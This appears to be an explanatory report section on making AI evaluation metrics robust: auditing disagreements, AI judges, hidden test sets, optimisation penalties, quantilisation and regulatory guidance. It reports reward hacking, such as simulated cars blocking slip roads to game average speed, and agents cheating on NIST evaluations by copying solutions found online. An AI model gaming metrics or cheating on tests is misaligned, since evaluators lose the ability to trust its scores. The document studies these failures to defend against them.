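When each review covers three storms, an unchanged system seems to get much better or worse more than half the time. It also fails an easy target more than a third of the time. Waiting five seasons nearly solves the problem, but by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model.

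Under the same assumptions, a fall as large as the port's, from 19 miles to 12, would happen by chance in about one in seven monthly comparisons.

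## Which safeguards work, and how well?

The port could get a steadier score by waiting for more storms, but waiting wouldn't help if the official forecast were wrong or the supplier were copying it. Those problems need other safeguards, most of which either take experts' time or make the system perform less well than it otherwise could.

### Reviewing the disagreements

When the reference is wrong, a correct answer from the system counts as an error. An operator who suspects this can ask an independent expert to review only the cases where the system's answer and the reference differ.

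Suppose a system and a reference give different answers to 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and an expert who reviews those 100 finds the system right in 60 and the reference right in 40. On the other 900, they are either both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference in accuracy. The system therefore has 20 more right answers and is 2 percentage points more accurate, which the expert can establish with 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The evidence is only moderate, since two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

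The review doesn't show how accurate the system or the reference is, because it misses the errors they share. The system is right 96% of the time if they share no errors, but only 76% of the time if both are wrong on 200 of the 900 questions they agree on. To estimate the number of shared errors, the expert also has to review a random sample of the agreements. If 5 of 90 sampled agreements are wrong, there are probably about 50 shared errors, which would make the system 91% accurate and the reference 89%. With a sample this small, the system's accuracy could still be anywhere from about 85% to 94%.

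Laboratories that evaluate medical tests have long used a similar method, but some make the mistake of also correcting the reference wherever a third test agrees with the new one, then recalculating the new test's score. In the example, this would raise the system's agreement from 90% to 96%. But an expert who tossed a coin would have raised it to about 95%, because the corrections can only turn mismatches into matches. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

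More careful studies report the third test's results separately. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test on 86 results where a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with an established one. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers left their original figures unchanged because they had retested only the disagreements and the third test could also be wrong.

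An unreliable expert makes the audit less informative. If the expert in the example were right only 80% of the time, the expected split would be 56 to 44, and the system's lead would look like 1.2 points instead of 2. An expert who tends to make the same mistakes as the reference could even reverse the result.

### Checking a random sample

The earlier correction for an AI judge's errors can fail when a hospital's note-writing software changes. Clinicians can avoid this by reviewing a new random sample of notes each time.

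Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two kinds of score. For an average, the formula is

estimate = judge's average on all notes − (judge's average − clinicians' average on the reviewed notes),

where both averages in the brackets come from the reviewed notes. Suppose a judge flags 14% of 10,000 notes as unsafe. Clinicians review 200 of them at random and find that 11.5% are unsafe, while the judge flagged 13.5% of the same 200. The judge's rate is two points too high on this sample, so the estimate for all the notes is 12%.

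The benefit is a narrower margin of error. How much narrower depends on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree. The table gives 95% margins for two possible judges.

| Method | Judge differs from clinicians on 10 of 200 notes | Judge differs on 20 of 200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' reviews only | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points |
| Original combined method | ±3.2 points | ±4.4 points |
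| Combined method with a tuned weight | ±2.8 points | ±3.7 points |

With the original method, a judge that matches the clinicians 90% of the time doesn't help, because unsafe notes are rare and most of the agreement is on obviously safe notes. The method can even do worse than the clinicians' reviews alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set the judge's weight, so a poor judge has little influence.

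Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the original method on six scientific problems, where it needed 15% to 60% fewer expert labels than the usual approach to detect an effect. For a question about protein structure, for example, it needed 316 labels instead of 799. When they instead treated all the predictions as correct, the confidence interval missed the true value in every case.

Researchers often check that an AI judge agrees well with people, then run ordinary statistical tests on its scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that this produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random noise to hide a small bias, such as a preference for longer answers, so the bias shows up as a false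 difference.

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends using a judge if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and not using it if that figure is below 0.2. At 0.4, using the judge helps at most as much as collecting about two-thirds more human reviews. His software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

A large number of poor labels can't make up for a lack of human ones. *The RAT* (2026) tested whether scores from an AI judge with many false positives could improve an evaluation that already had 200 human-labelled samples, and concluded that they couldn't replace even a modest amount of human labelling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests doing more of the human reviews where the judge's scores are less predictable.

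The estimate is trustworthy only if the evaluator controls how cases enter the sample. If clinicians reviewed only the notes that patients complained about, they would be measuring the judge's errors on an unusual set of notes. Even with random sampling, the clinicians can still be wrong. Where the real outcome is available, as with storm tracks, an operator should use it instead of expert judgment.

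### Using several metrics and withholding some

When people reward only what they measure, they encourage neglect of everything else. Manheim gives the example of a school that measures only reading and arithmetic, weighted at 50% each, which leaves science, art and physical education with a weight of zero. Even a crude measure of those subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them.

But adding the measures together produces a single target again. In an invented example, a port scores two forecasting systems out of 100 on three qualities.

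| System | Track accuracy | Steadiness | Wind accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 98 | 97 | 18 | 71 |

A supplier paid according to the average would deliver B, despite its terrible wind forecasts. With equal weights, the supplier benefits from giving up ten points on wind whenever doing so gains more than ten elsewhere. Changing the weights changes only how many points elsewhere are needed to make up for those lost on wind. A weighted sum would be safe if it included everything that mattered, with the right weights, but an operator who could write that sum would have little need for a proxy.

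Manheim is more favourable to combined metrics because their parts often reward different behaviour, which makes them harder to game. That seems right for employees with limited time, or when the main problem is random error. The argument is less reassuring when an AI system can search for the easiest way to raise the total. The port would do better to set a minimum for each quality, such as 50, which B would fail. A supplier might then do just enough to reach each minimum, and someone still has to choose the minimums. More metrics also don't help if the same trick works on all of them, just as testing pupils in more subjects won't stop them from cheating.

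Keeping a metric secret makes it harder to game. A developer can leave it out of training and out of the reports used to choose between versions, then use it as a final check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into their training data.

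The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now offers to test developers' models on data they haven't seen, according to Bordoloi (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme started with image analysis, so it doesn't yet cover most uses of AI.

Secrecy has its own drawbacks. People may think a hidden test is unfair, and fewer outsiders can look for errors in its answer key. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Manheim notes that people work out what a secret metric is from who gets rewarded, which is why schools write new exams every year. Similarly, a developer who checks 20 versions of a model against a withheld test and releases the best one has started optimising for that test.

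### Limiting optimisation

An operator can also optimise an imperfect proxy less, most simply by stopping early. In the earlier example using the formula from Gao and colleagues, the gold score peaked at 1.25 when the proxy picked the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of either six or 24 million would have given 0.8. Stopping much too early therefore still achieves nearly two-thirds of the possible gain, while continuing for long enough loses all of it. An operator who doesn't know where the peak is can have people rate a few answers at intervals and stop when the ratings level off.

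Another approach is to penalise a system for behaving differently from a trusted policy, meaning an existing way of acting that already works reasonably well. *Correlated Proxies* gives a lower limit on the true improvement from this approach:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy does things that the trusted one rarely does. The formula doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the trusted one never does.

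Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 1.6 standard deviations with a divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the proxy rises by 2 with a divergence of 16, the lower limit is −0.5, so the true reward may fall.

The researchers tested several penalties in simulations. In one simulation, of traffic, the goal was to reduce commuting time and the proxy was average speed. With no penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better.

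| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on actions and situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

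With no penalty, optimising the proxy did serious damage every time. The KL penalty, which is standard for chatbots, prevented nearly all of this damage but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. One reason is that small changes in actions can add up. For example, giving slightly less insulin each time can leave a patient with dangerous glucose levels. The last penalty covers the situations that a system's actions lead to as well as the actions themselves. Including the situations makes no difference for chatbots, which give a single answer in these tests. This penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement in the traffic simulation and 86% in the insulin simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

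These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work. The researchers reported each penalty at the strength that worked best, but an operator who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. Their theory suggests a suitable strength, but using it requires estimating r, which takes at least a small sample of true outcomes.

A more basic objection to the KL penalty is that it can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors occasionally occur. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of one million to an answer that the trusted chatbot would give once in 10¹⁸ times. A new chatbot that gives this answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.03, so a normal penalty would hardly discourage it. The square root of its chi-squared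 divergence is about a million, so a penalty based on that would be a much stronger deterrent. This protection requires the reward model's scores to have finite variance under the trusted chatbot. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, so the problem may be rare in practice.

A third approach, called quantilisation, is to choose at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the one with the highest score. The table gives the average true value of the option chosen when the candidates have the same true values and errors as in the earlier examples.

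| Choose at random from | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The top 1% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| The top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Being cautious loses about half of the available gain when errors are normally distributed, but gives a much better result when they are heavy-tailed. Quantilisation also limits the risk of a disaster. If a trusted policy causes a disaster in one in a million decisions, choosing at random from its top 10% raises that to at most one in 100,000, because no option becomes more than ten times as likely. This limit weakens quickly when a system makes a series of linked choices this way, because the factors of ten multiply.

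All of these methods assume the trusted policy is decent, and all make it harder for a system to do much better than that policy by acting very differently from it.

### Testing the metric

Limiting optimisation doesn't help much if the metric measured the wrong thing to begin with. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. Of the definitions the papers gave for what they were measuring, 47.8% were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

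Some faults are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics exam that some benchmarks reuse, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, choosing questions that represent it, holding some questions back and studying the errors that models make. For example, if models fail a reasoning test because they format their answers wrongly, the test partly measures formatting. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether benchmarks that follow it predict real-world performance any better. Most papers in their review had only one main reviewer, and agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 papers reviewed twice.

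*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a more direct check. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and follow scores on tests of other abilities less closely. The port could check whether its monthly distance follows track error more closely than it follows the difficulty of that month's storms. This check can still mislead if all the tests share a fault, such as questions that models have memorised.

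Manheim recommends asking how people might game a metric before introducing it, and setting a date to review it. In a short meeting at the port, someone would probably have pointed out that the supplier could copy the official forecast. Manheim bases his advice on examples and argument rather than experiments, and he accepts that careful design takes time that a minor metric may not justify.

### What official guidance asks for

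As of late 2026, most US guidance on AI benchmarks is voluntary, and some is still in draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on one draft until 31 March 2026. Another NIST document recommends statistical models that, in many cases, measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrated them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In August, NIST published a draft method for organisations designing their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all testing.

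NIST's AI centre also built an AI tool to search transcripts of its own past tests for cheating, which Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, the tool found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. Such tools can miss cheating, but NIST recommends them because spot checks may miss it when it is rare. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 60% chance of seeing none of it.

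NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated testing. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results or how evaluators should build their own tests, which are among the hardest questions.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose throughout their use, and requires developers to state each system's accuracy and the metrics used in its instructions. It doesn't specify a metric or a pass mark, so a developer could still choose a flattering metric. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

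### Should metrics be targets at all?

Some critics think that organisations should often stop using metrics as targets. Manheim describes a UK reading test that researchers developed to identify children who needed help. The authorities soon began using it to judge schools and teachers as well. He also cites research that found that giving civil servants autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely. He argues that it is better to use no metric when one would distort behaviour more than it helps.

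People who judge without metrics have biases too. Manheim acknowledges that staff may flatter colleagues who rate them, or undermine one another when competing for rewards. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the health-cost algorithm, and the three experts who graded the knee X-rays often disagreed. But OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o even though its scores looked good, and staff in Allegheny County reduced the racial gap that their screening tool would have produced.

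Manheim suggests keeping the measurements as feedback but not attaching rewards to them. If its monthly distance changed suddenly, the port could look at individual forecasts without changing the supplier's fee. It could also test its own staff's judgement by having the harbour master write down the reasons for each closure before the storm arrives, then comparing them with what happens, although it would take several seasons to learn much.
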